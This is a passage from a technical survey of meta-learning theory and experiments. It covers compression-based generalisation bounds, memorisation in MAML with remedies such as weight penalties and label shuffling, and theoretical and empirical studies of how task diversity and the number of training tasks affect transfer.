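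The most informative bounds for a large network come from compression. In *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025) learn k directions in weight space that all tasks share, instead of training all the weights of each task's network separately. Each direction is described by l numbers, and each task needs only k more to specify its position along the directions. With m tasks, this makes k + lk/m numbers per task, the same form as Baxter's a + b/m.

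On 30 tasks made from CIFAR-10, about 27 numbers per task were enough for a Vision Transformer, an image network with 5.5 million weights, to reach 90% of the accuracy of separately trained networks. Learning each task alone in a random subspace required 200 numbers per task.

Their bound on the gap is close to √[(b ln 2)/(2mn)], where b is the number of bits needed to describe all m models and mn is the total number of training samples, which is 37,440 for the 30 tasks. If each of the 800 learned numbers took eight bits, the bound would be about 0.24. Storing 30 full networks at 32 bits per weight would raise it to about 220.

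Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, tightened the analysis and allowed tasks to have different sample sizes. For a Vision Transformer of the same size, pretrained on ImageNet, they bounded the average error rate at 0.27 for tasks with three CIFAR-10 classes and 0.59 for tasks with ten CIFAR-100 classes. Guessing would give error rates of 0.67 and 0.90, so both bounds are informative. The older type of bound gave 0.31 and 0.60.

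These values apply to recurring tasks, and the models learn their task-specific numbers during joint training instead of adapting from a MAML initialisation. Zakerinia and Lampert also prove a bound for new tasks, which adds a second penalty that depends on m. With 30 tasks and 95% confidence, this penalty alone would raise a bound of 0.27 to about 0.58, even if the learned procedure were identical to its prior. With 1,000 independent tasks, the bound would be 0.33.

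No one appears to have computed a tight bound on a current large network's loss on new tasks. The largest meta-learned language model of Tandon and colleagues has 3 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as this Vision Transformer.

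## Initialisations that memorise the training tasks

A network with enough parameters can reach a low meta-training loss without learning to adapt. It identifies each training task from the query input and produces the right answer from its weights, without using the support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) named this problem memorisation in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* and proposed a remedy.

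### Predictions that ignore the support set

Let x be a query input, ŷ the model's prediction for it, S the support set and w the initialisation. Memorisation is complete if

I(ŷ; S | x, w) = 0

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the prediction and the support set, given x and w. It is zero if swapping the support set for another never changes the prediction. In MAML, this means that adaptation hardly alters the model, so a simple test for memorisation is to measure accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation. If accuracy is already high, the initialisation has memorised those tasks.

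Ignoring the support set is a problem only if new tasks, unlike the training tasks, require information that only their support sets contain.

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training samples but does badly on fresh samples from the same source. A memorising model can do well on fresh samples from the training tasks, because it has learned a correct function for each, and still fail on new tasks. Rₘ(w) − F(w) is then small, and R(w) − Rₘ(w), the other part of the meta-generalisation gap, is large. Held-out samples from the training tasks therefore can't reveal memorisation.

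*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) distinguishes memorisation from learner overfitting, where the model does use the support set, but in a way that works only on the training tasks. With learner overfitting, accuracy on the training tasks is low before adaptation and high after it, while accuracy on new tasks stays low.

### Fixed and shuffled labels

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function from inputs to labels can solve them all. For example, one task may label dogs 0 and cats 1, and another may label cats 0 and dogs 1. Few-shot image benchmarks normally create these conflicts by numbering the classes at random in each task. A model that ignores the support set then gets only 20% of five-class queries right on average, so it has to use the support set to do better.

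Yin and colleagues removed this protection by giving each character a permanent label. In their 20-class version of Omniglot, each label covers 60 of the 1,200 training characters, and a task contains one character per label. This allows about 4 × 10³⁵ different tasks, but a single function that stores the label of each of the 1,200 characters solves them all. The table shows the percentage accuracy of MAML with and without their penalty on information stored in the weights.

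| Fixed-label test | MAML, training tasks before adaptation | MAML, new tasks | With penalty, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 image each | 99.2 | 7.8 | 83.3 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 images each | 45.1 | 50.7 | 94.1 |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 image each | 99.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 images each | 21.0 | 41.6 | 53.8 |

With one image per class, MAML had memorised the training tasks almost completely and did little better than chance on new tasks. In the last row, accuracy before adaptation is close to the 20% expected by chance, so MAML had not memorised the training tasks, and the penalty's 12-point gain must come from reducing another kind of overfitting. The 45.1% in the second row is an average over training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.9 points.

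Shuffling labels usually also puts classes together in new combinations. Rajendran and colleagues separated these two effects on miniImageNet with one image per class. When they kept the training classes in fixed groups of five with fixed labels, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised accuracy to 42.7%, and forming new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the labels. The order of the labels does not affect prototypical networks, whose accuracy was 32.5% with the fixed groups, shuffled or not, and 37.2% with new groups.

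Two of the fixed-label MAML runs differed only in their random seed, but one failed through memorisation and the other through learner overfitting.

### Recognising an object and recalling its orientation

Labels cannot always be shuffled. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends drugs from a patient's symptoms and medical history, with each patient as a task. Shuffling the prescriptions would destroy the relationship the system has to learn. Without shuffling, however, the system may memorise the training patients and ignore a new patient's history.

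Their main experiment has the same difficulty. Each task is to predict how far an object in a grey-scale image has turned from its reference orientation, which is fixed for that object, but no image is marked as showing it. The dataset has 100 rendered images of each of 65 objects, including aeroplanes, sofas and television monitors. Yin and colleagues used 50 objects for training and 15 for testing. Each task has 15 support images and 15 query images, each labelled with its angle, rescaled to between 0 and 10.

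A network can solve the training tasks by recognising each object and working out its angle from a stored reference orientation. It has no stored reference for a new object. The image shows which way the object faces, but the network needs the labelled support images to determine which direction counts as zero.

An example, which is not from the paper, shows why meta-training may favour memorisation. Suppose the network already measures every object's direction correctly and only needs to add an offset, which has variance 1 across objects. One adaptation step of size ½ halves the error in the offset. If the network starts from the average offset, the loss after adaptation (half the squared error) is 0.125 on both training and new objects. If it stores the offset of every training object, its training loss is zero, but on a new object it may start from the offset of a similar-looking training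 object. If the two offsets are unrelated, the loss after adaptation is 0.25, twice as high as without memorisation.

Yin and colleagues observed the same conflict in the real experiment. Training ended in either a memorising or an adapting solution, depending on the learning rate and the random starting weights and batches. The memorising solutions had lower training error, so choosing the run with the lowest training loss would have selected a memorising solution.

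MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39 on the test objects, and the penalty on the weights reduced it to 2.26. If the scale from 0 to 10 covers a full turn, these are typical errors of about 84 and 54 degrees. Training one network on all the objects and then fine-tuning it on the support set gave a mean squared error of 7.33.

They also tested conditional neural processes (CNPs), in which one network summarises the support set and a second uses the summary to make predictions. Without the penalty, the CNP's error was 8.48, about the same as always answering 5 when all angles are equally likely. The penalty reduced the error to 2.89, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced it only to 6.86.

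### Limiting the information a network stores

The remedy restricts the routes by which a network can produce an answer without the support set. Yin and colleagues tested two versions.

The first version limits how much information about a query image can pass through the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from the image. It makes these values random and penalises the KL divergence of their distribution from a standard normal one. However, the network can get around this limit by computing the angle first and passing on only the result, which takes few bits. In the pose experiment, whether this version prevented memorisation depended on the learning rate.

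The second version limits the weights, and it led to adaptation at every learning rate tested. Each penalised weight has a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation, and meta-training minimises

average query loss + λ · KL(weight distribution ‖ standard normal distribution)

A weight adds nothing to the penalty if its distribution stays standard normal, but narrowing its standard deviation to 0.01 adds at least 4.1 nats. Storing precise facts about 50 objects therefore incurs a large penalty, even if each answer is short. In MAML, the penalty applies only to the early layers, which adaptation leaves unchanged, so the later layers can still adapt freely.

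The strength λ has to suit the problem. If λ is too small, the network memorises the training tasks, and if it is too large, the network cannot store what the tasks have in common.

In a test with sine waves, the training waves had 20 different amplitudes, and an extra input identified the amplitude of each. At test time, this input was random and therefore misleading. In one of two settings, MAML had a squared error of 0.46 without the penalty, 0.17 with the penalty on the activations and 0.16 with it on the weights. The weight penalty had pushed the connections from the extra input close to zero, so the network had to estimate the amplitude from the support points.

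Yin and colleagues also derive the weight penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound. But with 50 tasks and 15 query images each, that bound is below 1 at 95% confidence only if the KL divergence is below about 2 nats, so the support for the penalty comes from the experiments.

### Randomising the labels

Rajendran and colleagues change the tasks rather than restrict the network. Their method, meta-augmentation, draws a random value ε for each task and uses it to transform the support and query labels in the same way. ε is a reordering of the class labels in classification and a shift added to every angle in pose prediction. The same image then has different correct answers in different tasks, and only the support set shows which one applies.

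Let H(Y|X) be the uncertainty about a label when the input is known, and Y′ the transformed label. If the input and the transformed label together determine both ε and the original label, then

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε)

With four equally likely shifts, H(ε) is 2 bits, so even a network that has memorised every training object must get 2 bits from the support set to predict the shifted angles.

In the pose experiment, the best number of possible shifts was two for plain MAML and four for a version with random weights. More shifts made both versions underfit. Weight decay also caused part of MAML's original error. Removing it lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and adding random shifts lowered it further to 2.34. With weight decay, the shifts only reduced the error to 4.99.

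Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that a network can learn a constant shift by adjusting a single bias term, so it learns little from the altered tasks. In pose prediction, though, the only difference between a new object and one with a known reference orientation is a missing constant. The objection is more serious for problems where new tasks differ in more complicated ways.

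### Later methods and repeated experiments

Yao, Huang and colleagues propose MetaMix, which trains the outer loop on weighted averages of support and query samples, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* (Yao, Zhang and Finn, 2021) also averages samples from two different tasks to create new tasks. Both papers and *C-Mixup* (2022), a paper on averaging samples in regression, repeated the pose experiment with the earlier remedies. The table gives the squared error on new objects.

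| Source | MAML | Weight penalty | Random shifts | MetaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 5.39 | 2.26 | – | – |
| Rajendran and colleagues, no weight decay | 3.74 | – | 2.34 | – |
| Yao, Huang and colleagues | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Yao, Zhang and Finn | 2.38 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.06 |
| *C-Mixup* | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.14 |

In the last three comparisons, plain MAML does almost as well as Yin and colleagues' penalised version, which improves on it by at most 0.14. Rajendran and colleagues could not reproduce the original 2.26 either, despite using the published code and the authors' advice, and suggest that a setting such as a learning rate may have differed. In Yao, Zhang and Finn's comparison, averaging samples from different tasks gave the lowest error, 1.98. Because there were only 15 test objects, small differences between methods may not carry over to other objects.

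With fixed labels on Omniglot, using 20 classes and one image each, Yao, Huang and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for MAML and 89.3% with the weight penalty, whereas Yin and colleagues had found 7.8% and 83.3%. MetaMix, combined with a method that swaps some features between classes, reached 92.1%. Fixed labels therefore make memorisation possible, but whether it happens depends heavily on the details of training.

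A larger test used 4,276 drug assays, each with a few compounds to rank by their activity against one protein. The model was a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer. Averaged over four random choices of 100 test assays, the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.27 without a remedy, 0.28 with the weight penalty, 0.29 with random shifts and 0.32 with MetaMix.

There is less evidence for other remedies. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, reward large distances between the adapted parameters of different tasks. They report an accuracy gain of about 36% on fixed-label Omniglot, although parameters can move far apart without changing the predictions. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradients to steer training away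 from solutions that memorise the training tasks. They also propose retraining the initialisation on the loss of a test task, but that task can then no longer be used to measure performance on new tasks.

### Whether more tasks prevent memorisation

The fixed-label tests show that recombining the same classes into new tasks does not prevent memorisation. More tasks help only if each one adds new information to memorise, so that the total eventually exceeds the network's capacity.

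In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this by varying the number of tasks and the size of the network. They created tasks from handwritten digits by scrambling the images with a random matrix and reordering the labels. An ordinary network that received one image at a time could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size but failed on new ones.

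A transformer that also received labelled examples from the task went through three stages as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it memorised them, and seeing more examples did not improve its predictions. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but they did not improve its predictions on new tasks, so using the support set is not enough for generalisation. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned from examples of new tasks, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

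With more tasks, the loss also stayed on a plateau for longer, and some runs with small batches were still on it after 50,000 steps. Giving some of the training data a fixed label order removed the plateau, and the network memorised first and then generalised. These transformers adapt without gradient steps, so the threshold of 8,192 tasks does not apply to MAML.

For MAML, the evidence is less direct. In Rajendran and colleagues' experiments on Omniglot, accuracy was 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% with fully shuffled labels. They attribute the small difference to sufficient training data, since Omniglot has 1,200 training characters and miniImageNet only 64 training classes. But Omniglot's images are also much simpler, and they stopped training at the best validation accuracy, which could also explain the result. Yao, Zhang and Finn did vary the number of miniImageNet classes, and MAML's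 one-image accuracy rose from 38.3% with 12 classes to 46.9% with 64. However, they shuffled the labels, so this improvement does not come from preventing complete memorisation.

Memorisation does not contradict the bounds for new tasks. In Maurer's argument, the expected gap equals the average increase in a training task's loss when another task replaces it in training. In the offset example, this increase is 0.25 for any number of objects that the network can store, so the stability β′ is at least 0.125. The bound of order 1/√m requires β′ to fall as 1/m, so it does not apply here.

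The PAC-Bayes penalty of about √(KL/(2m)) leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that memorising each object adds 5 bits, or 3.5 nats, to the KL divergence, enough to distinguish 32 orientations. The KL divergence then grows in proportion to m, so the penalty stays at about 1.3 and the bound is vacuous. A network that could store one bit per weight would need only 100,000 weights to memorise 20,000 objects. The penalty starts to shrink only when there are more tasks than the network can memorise.

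## Task diversity and how many training tasks are enough

If the training tasks are all alike, ten thousand of them may be no more useful than one. Bounds that depend only on the number of tasks, m, still hold in that case because they cover only new tasks from the same environment, which are just as alike. A guarantee for other kinds of task needs a further assumption about task diversity, which is how much the training tasks differ from one another by a stated measure.

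### Many tasks in one direction

Suppose that each task is to predict a number from d inputs, and that the correct prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights θᵢ differ between tasks but always lie in the same k-dimensional subspace:

θᵢ = Baᵢ

All tasks share the matrix B, whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The k numbers in aᵢ are specific to task i. A learner that knows B has to find only k numbers for a new task, so it needs about k samples instead of about d. With d = 100 and k = 5, that is about a twentieth of the data.

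Now suppose that only the first number in aᵢ is ever nonzero in the training tasks. Even a million such tasks, each with unlimited data, reveal only the first of B's five columns. If a new task's weights are equally likely to point in any direction of the subspace, on average four fifths of their squared length lies in directions that training never revealed. Five training tasks with unlimited data would determine the whole subspace if their weights were linearly independent.

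The k × k matrix Ψ = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ measures this kind of diversity. Its eigenvalues give the average squared size of the tasks along k perpendicular directions. For tasks of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1. With k = 5, they all equal 1/5 if the tasks cover the five directions evenly, and they are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 if every task lies along one direction. The smallest eigenvalue times m is roughly the number of tasks that provide information about the weakest direction. With k = 2, if each task has a 99% chance of pointing in one direction and a 1% chance of pointing in the other, 1,000 tasks include about ten of the rarer kind on average, and 100 tasks have a 37% chance of including none.

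Whether the gap matters depends on the new tasks. If they come from the same environment, only 1% of them need the rare direction, so missing it hardly raises the transfer risk. This is why Baxter's theorem needs no assumption about task diversity. If many of the test tasks need that direction, the initialisation fails often, even if its transfer risk was low in the training environment.

### Fine-tuning a roughly shared representation

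Real tasks are unlikely to share a subspace exactly. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, therefore let each task change the representation slightly:

θᵢ = (B + Δᵢ)aᵢ, where the size of Δᵢ is at most δ₀

The method resembles MAML. It looks for a B that needs only a small change to fit each training task when paired with a suitable aᵢ. On a new task, it adapts both parts by gradient descent, staying within a limited distance of the starting point. Unlike MAML, it does not hold out query sets.

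The diversity premise is that all the aᵢ have about the same length and that the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ is at least a constant fraction of 1/k, so no direction can be much rarer than the others. Let S be the total variance of the inputs. For noise of variance 1, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the excess error on a new task is then at most of order

k/K + δ₀√(S/K) + k · [kd/(mn) + k/n + δ₀√(S/n)]

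The first two terms come from having only K samples of the new task. The bracket is the error left over from training, and only its first term falls as tasks are added. That term is k/n times d/m, because B has kd entries and all mn training samples help to estimate them. Once there are more training tasks (m) than inputs (d), it is smaller than the k/n term beside it, and adding tasks does little to lower the bound. The factor k before the bracket allows for a new task that points in the direction the training tasks cover least. It disappears if the error is averaged over evenly spread new tasks.

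The theorem requires both n and K to be well above d, which limits its relevance to few-shot learning. With 100 input variables, the new task must have well over 100 samples, enough for ordinary regression to give a reasonable answer without any other tasks. Chua and colleagues also assume that the training problem has been solved exactly, so they analyse gradient descent only on the new task.

The paper compares this method with one that freezes the representation during training, so that every training task must use the same B. In its example, the inputs vary strongly in k directions and weakly in all others. Each task's weights have a part of length 1 in the strong directions and a much longer part in a fixed k-dimensional subspace of the weak ones. The short part contributes twice as much to the predictions as the long one, because its inputs vary more. A frozen representation with room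 for k directions therefore stores the strong directions, even with unlimited training tasks, and the long part must be learned from scratch on every new task. The frozen method's worst-case error is of order d/K, no better than that of a learner without training tasks.

If training takes fine-tuning into account, a small change can supply the short part, so the representation stores the long part. What the shared representation has to learn therefore depends on what fine-tuning can supply. With such training, the error is of order 1/√K whenever that is smaller than d/K. For d = 1,000 and K = 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.1.

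For general models, Chua and colleagues adapt a definition of diversity from Tripuraneni and colleagues. For any candidate initialisation, let E_train be the average excess loss on the training tasks after the best permitted adaptation, and E_new the same average for new tasks. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every candidate satisfies

E_new ≤ E_train/ν + ε

In the one-direction case, an initialisation that stores only the first column of B has an E_train of zero but a positive E_new. The constant ε must then be at least as large as E_new, so the guarantee is vacuous. This definition states exactly what transfer requires, but checking it requires knowing the new tasks.

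### ANIL and the reuse of features

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2020 that MAML succeeds mainly by learning reusable features, even though its objective does not explicitly include a representation. Their evidence was that adaptation hardly changed the earlier layers of their networks. They also introduced ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the last layer and typically did at least as well as MAML on few-shot image classification.

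Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, explain how this can happen in the linear example with an exactly shared subspace. Their model has a first layer, which should learn the subspace, and a last layer of k numbers, called the head. Let E be the part of the first layer that lies outside the true subspace. For first-order ANIL with unlimited data per task, one round of meta-training changes it to

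E(I − βΨ′)

where β is the outer step size and Ψ′ is the average of a′ᵢa′ᵢᵀ over the tasks in the round, with a′ᵢ the head after adaptation to task i. The error shrinks in each direction in proportion to how strongly the adapted heads point that way. Diverse tasks produce diverse heads, which correct the first layer in all k directions.

For example, let k = 2 and β = 0.2, and suppose that Ψ′ stays the same throughout training. If its eigenvalues are both 0.5, the error falls by 10% per round and is below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the error in the weaker direction takes about 2,300 rounds to fall below 1%, and if all tasks point the same way, it never falls.

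Training without adaptation has the same difficulty even when the tasks are diverse, because all tasks share a single head and each round can therefore improve at most one direction. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, this head pointed in roughly the same direction throughout training, and the model failed to recover the subspace.

The theorems require the tasks in every round to cover all k directions, which takes at least k tasks per round. Under this condition, ANIL approaches the true subspace exponentially fast. Let κ² be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ. With the largest step sizes the theorem permits, its bound on the number of rounds grows as κ⁶. In the example with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01, this makes the bound almost a million times larger than for evenly spread tasks, where κ is 1, although the calculation above gives a factor of about 50.

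ANIL's first layer must also start within a distance of about 0.95 from the true subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random start rarely meets this condition when d is much larger than k. For example, with d = 100 and k = 5, the distance is almost always above 0.99. MAML must start closer, at a distance of order k^(−0.75)κ^(−1.5), because changing the first layer during adaptation can interfere with learning it. First-order MAML also requires the average of the tasks' heads to be close to zero.

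These results directly cover adaptation by one gradient step per task, but the MAML results assume unlimited samples. With limited samples, Collins and colleagues give guarantees only for ANIL. If each round uses r new tasks, ANIL needs on the order of k³ + k³d/r samples per task, and its first-order version needs on the order of k² + (dk + k³)/r. With d = 10,000, k = 5 and r = 1,000, these formulas give 1,375 samples per task for ANIL and 75 for the first-order version, compared with 10,000 for learning a task alone. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

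### Learners that adapt without gradient steps

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) gives an explicit condition on the number of training tasks. Each task i has two clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μᵢ and −μᵢ, and a point's label y (1 or −1) indicates which cloud it belongs to. The noise around each centre has variance 1 in every direction. The centres lie at distance R from the origin, in directions spread evenly over a k-dimensional subspace shared by all tasks, so the tasks are diverse by assumption.

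The simplified transformer takes K labelled examples of a new task and averages y times x over them to get s, an estimate of the centre. It classifies a new point x by the sign of s·Wx. Training determines only the matrix W, which stays fixed on new tasks, so adapting to them takes no gradient steps.

An ideal W would project the data onto the shared subspace and remove the noise in the other d − k directions. Magen and Vardi prove that the trained W behaves much like this projection if m is at least of order dk/R² and n is at least of order d/R². The transformer then reaches a small constant error with about k/R⁴ examples of the new task, up to logarithmic factors. Even a learner given the subspace needs about that many, and one with no training tasks needs about d/R⁴. For d = 500, k = 30 and R = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, these conditions require 3,750 training tasks of 125 samples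 each. The transformer can then learn a new task from about two examples, compared with 31 for a learner with no training tasks.

The guarantee weakens gradually when there are too few training tasks. The error bound falls exponentially in a quantity proportional to √m, so having a quarter of the required tasks halves the exponent. Magen and Vardi say the required m does not depend on d, because dk/R² depends only on k and the signal-to-noise ratio R/√d. But if each additional input adds its own noise and R stays the same, the ratio falls and the required number of tasks grows in proportion to d.

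The result also depends on the centres being evenly spread. If all the training centres lay along one line, a W that projected onto that line would work for every training task but discard most of the signal in a typical new one.

In Chua and colleagues' bound, more training data lower the error left over from training but leave the k/K term unchanged. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, proved in June 2026 that training data can also improve the rate at which the error falls with K. Their bound on the excess error is of order

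(K/ln K)^(−β* + c/(ln n)^γ)

where β* is the best rate that any of the available feature extractors guarantees on all tasks, c is a constant, and γ is between 0 and 1. As n grows, the exponent approaches −β*.

The improvement therefore comes from the samples per task, but the number of tasks (called domains in the paper) must also grow, at least on the order of (ln n)^(1+νγ), where ν describes how rare some kinds of task are. This assumes that, for any task, the chance of drawing another whose error falls at a rate within δ of its own is at least of order δ^ν. With γ = 1 and ν = 2, this gives about 330 tasks for n = 1,000 and 2,640 for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors. With c = 1 and K = 100, that thousandfold increase in samples lowers the error bound by only about 20%.

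The theorem applies to a method that chooses the features allowing the simplest final predictor on the hardest training task, then fits a new predictor to each new task by least squares. This method is not MAML. Fukuchi and colleagues have not yet found a concrete class of features that meets all their assumptions. Their experiments instead train MAML and other methods with an added penalty on the weights. The penalty improved later fine-tuning, but the experiments do not test the condition on the number of tasks.

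### Repeating the same few tasks

For images, nobody knows the shared subspace or its dimension, so researchers have tested diversity by changing which tasks a model trains on. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) compared eight ways of choosing training tasks for six meta-learning methods, testing them all on the same 1,024 new tasks. The table gives MAML's accuracy in per cent for five classes with one image each. tieredImageNet is a larger image dataset with 608 classes, and its test classes differ more from its training classes.

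| Training tasks | Diversity score | Omniglot | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random tasks throughout | 1.00 | 98.4 | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| One batch of tasks, repeated in every round | 0.00 | 97.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| One new task per round, repeated within the batch | 0.00 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 49.6 |
| One new task per round, used once | 0.00 | 93.8 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| One task, repeated throughout | 0.00 | 85.5 | 36.7 | 34.1 |
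| Tasks with very different classes | 12.86 | 97.6 | 48.1 | 51.2 |

Repeating a single batch of tasks barely reduced MAML's performance on miniImageNet, and choosing more varied classes did not improve it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that task diversity brings no clear benefit and question whether the additional tasks are necessary.

However, the repeated batch is more varied than its score suggests. Only the choice of classes is repeated, while the images and the order of the labels still change. The batch's 32 five-class tasks include, on average, about 59 of miniImageNet's 64 training classes, whereas a single repeated task includes only five. In a linear last layer, only the differences between the classes' weight vectors affect the choice of label, so one five-class task can reveal at most four directions in feature space, and a batch with 59 classes up to 58. Accuracy was 36.7% for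 the single task and 48.8% for the batch, which fits this account.

On Omniglot and tieredImageNet, the same batch size covers at most 160 classes, a smaller share of the dataset, and the repetition reduced accuracy somewhat. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 2.8% on Omniglot, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on tieredImageNet. The number of classes had a much larger effect in Yao, Zhang and Finn's miniImageNet experiment, so new combinations of familiar classes seem to add much less than new classes do.

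The diversity score does not reflect this difference. Kumar and colleagues represent each class by a feature vector, average the class vectors to represent a task, and average the task vectors to represent a batch. The score is the squared volume spanned by the vectors of several batches. If every batch is the same, the score is zero, whether the batch contains five classes or 59. The score also increases with variety within a task. Five very different classes are easy to tell apart, so such tasks may provide less practice in the finer distinctions that random test tasks require.

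Some of the other differences in the table come from the amount of training. When Kumar and colleagues trained for longer with one new task per round, used once, MAML's accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 41.8% to 45.8%. Other methods were more sensitive to repetition than MAML. With one repeated batch, matching networks' accuracy on Omniglot fell from 94.7% to 76.1%. The accuracy of CNAPs, which uses a second network to adjust the classifier, fell from 64.5% to 60.9% on miniImageNet.

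On sine waves with five adaptation samples, MAML had a squared error of 0.79 after training on one repeated task and 0.94 after training on random tasks. With ten samples, training on random tasks gave the lower error, 0.50 compared with 0.54. The five-sample result is difficult to explain because a single wave contains no information about how waves differ, so it needs replication before it counts as evidence against task diversity.

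### MAML against pre-training on the same classes

Diversity might also determine whether meta-learning is worth using instead of a simpler method, which trains one network to recognise all the training classes at once, freezes it, and fits only a new last layer to each test task. Several studies had found that this pre-training matches or beats meta-learning. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, suggest that the benchmarks' tasks were too similar for the methods to perform differently.

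Miranda and colleagues' diversity coefficient uses a network, called a probe, that is fixed except for its last layer. For each task, they fit that layer and record how sensitive the probe's predictions are to each of the probe's weights. The coefficient is the average cosine distance between these sensitivity patterns for two random tasks. It is 0 if the patterns always match and 1 if they never overlap. For miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, another few-shot image dataset, it was between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the probe. Miranda and colleagues consider these values low.

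They then compared MAML with pre-training, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training each until it stopped improving. The table shows results for a five-layer network on miniImageNet with five images per class.

| Training | Adaptation to the new task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Five gradient steps on all layers | 62.4 ± 1.6 |
| MAML | New last layer only | 59.7 ± 1.4 |
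| Pre-training | New last layer only | 60.1 ± 1.4 |
| Pre-training | Five gradient steps on all layers | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

MAML may have a small lead over the other method, with a best result of 62.4% against 60.1%. Miranda and colleagues treat these results as equivalent because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, but overlap does not establish that they are equal. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.1 points, slightly less than the observed 2.3. Accuracy was similar for networks with between four and 32 filters per layer, so network size does not explain the result.

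The second row is consistent with feature reuse, since a new last layer on unchanged features gives most of MAML's accuracy. However, MAML's features differ from those learned by pre-training. Miranda and colleagues found that the two networks' earlier layers differed greatly, even though their final predictions were similar.

The success of pre-training is consistent with the result of Collins and colleagues, whose model failed without adaptation, because that model had a single head for all tasks. A network that classifies 64 classes has a separate weight vector for each class. The differences between these vectors can span up to 63 dimensions, so ordinary training can also correct the features in many directions at once.

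The comparison on real images does not test whether low diversity is the cause, because both datasets have low diversity coefficients. Miranda and colleagues varied diversity in synthetic tasks, where each class is a cloud of random points. The two methods performed equally well at low diversity, but pre-training outperformed MAML as diversity increased. A 2023 follow-up by Miranda and others found the opposite on average, with pre-training slightly ahead on less diverse datasets and MAML slightly ahead on more diverse ones. Low diversity may make the two methods perform similarly, but the evidence does not establish which is better when diversity is high.

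### Diversity and accuracy across twelve datasets

Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, used the same coefficient to compare twelve image datasets, including photographs of birds, flowers and aircraft. They trained the same type of network on each dataset in five ways and calculated R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that the coefficient explains.

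| Training | R² for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.15 |
| First-order MAML, 5 steps | 0.17 |
| First-order MAML, 10 steps | 0.15 |
| MAML with second derivatives, 5 steps | 0.40 |
| MAML with second derivatives, 10 steps | 0.42 |

All five correlations were positive, but if each dataset counts as one data point, only the two for full MAML are significant at the 5% level, which requires an R² of at least about 0.33. The stronger correlation for full MAML suggests that it makes better use of diverse data, but Selva and colleagues do not test whether its R² differs significantly from the others.

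They also did not control the amount of training data. The more diverse datasets may also happen to be larger, in which case size could produce the same correlation. They argue that the trend is still informative because the coefficient is designed not to depend on dataset size, but that does not rule out an effect of size on the results. Difficulty is another possible cause. Omniglot had a coefficient of 0.159, the highest of any dataset that was not a mixture or designed for high diversity, and its simple drawings are also unusually easy to classify.

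With one probe, the coefficients ranged only from 0.106 to 0.180. Even the four datasets designed for high diversity scored only between 0.171 and 0.180. With the same type of probe, miniImageNet scored 0.117, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but well within the range of ordinary image datasets.

Selva and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Kumar and colleagues, who mostly changed how one dataset's classes were combined into tasks, while Selva and colleagues compared datasets with different classes and kinds of image. The studies also measured diversity differently. The repeated batch that scored zero on Kumar and colleagues' measure would have about the same diversity coefficient as all of miniImageNet, because the average distance between 32 random tasks is a fair estimate of the average over all tasks.

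Neither measure corresponds to the premise of the theorems, which concerns the direction that the training tasks cover least. If tasks in the linear example divide evenly among all five perpendicular directions, the average cosine distance between two random tasks is 0.8. If they divide evenly among only four, it is 0.75, even though the training tasks then contain no information about the fifth. The smallest eigenvalue of Ψ distinguishes the two cases better, because it is 0.2 in the first and 0 in the second. The nearest equivalent for image networks would be to measure how evenly the adapted last layers of different tasks cover the feature space. None of the three experimental studies did this.

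## Few-shot tasks from a different domain

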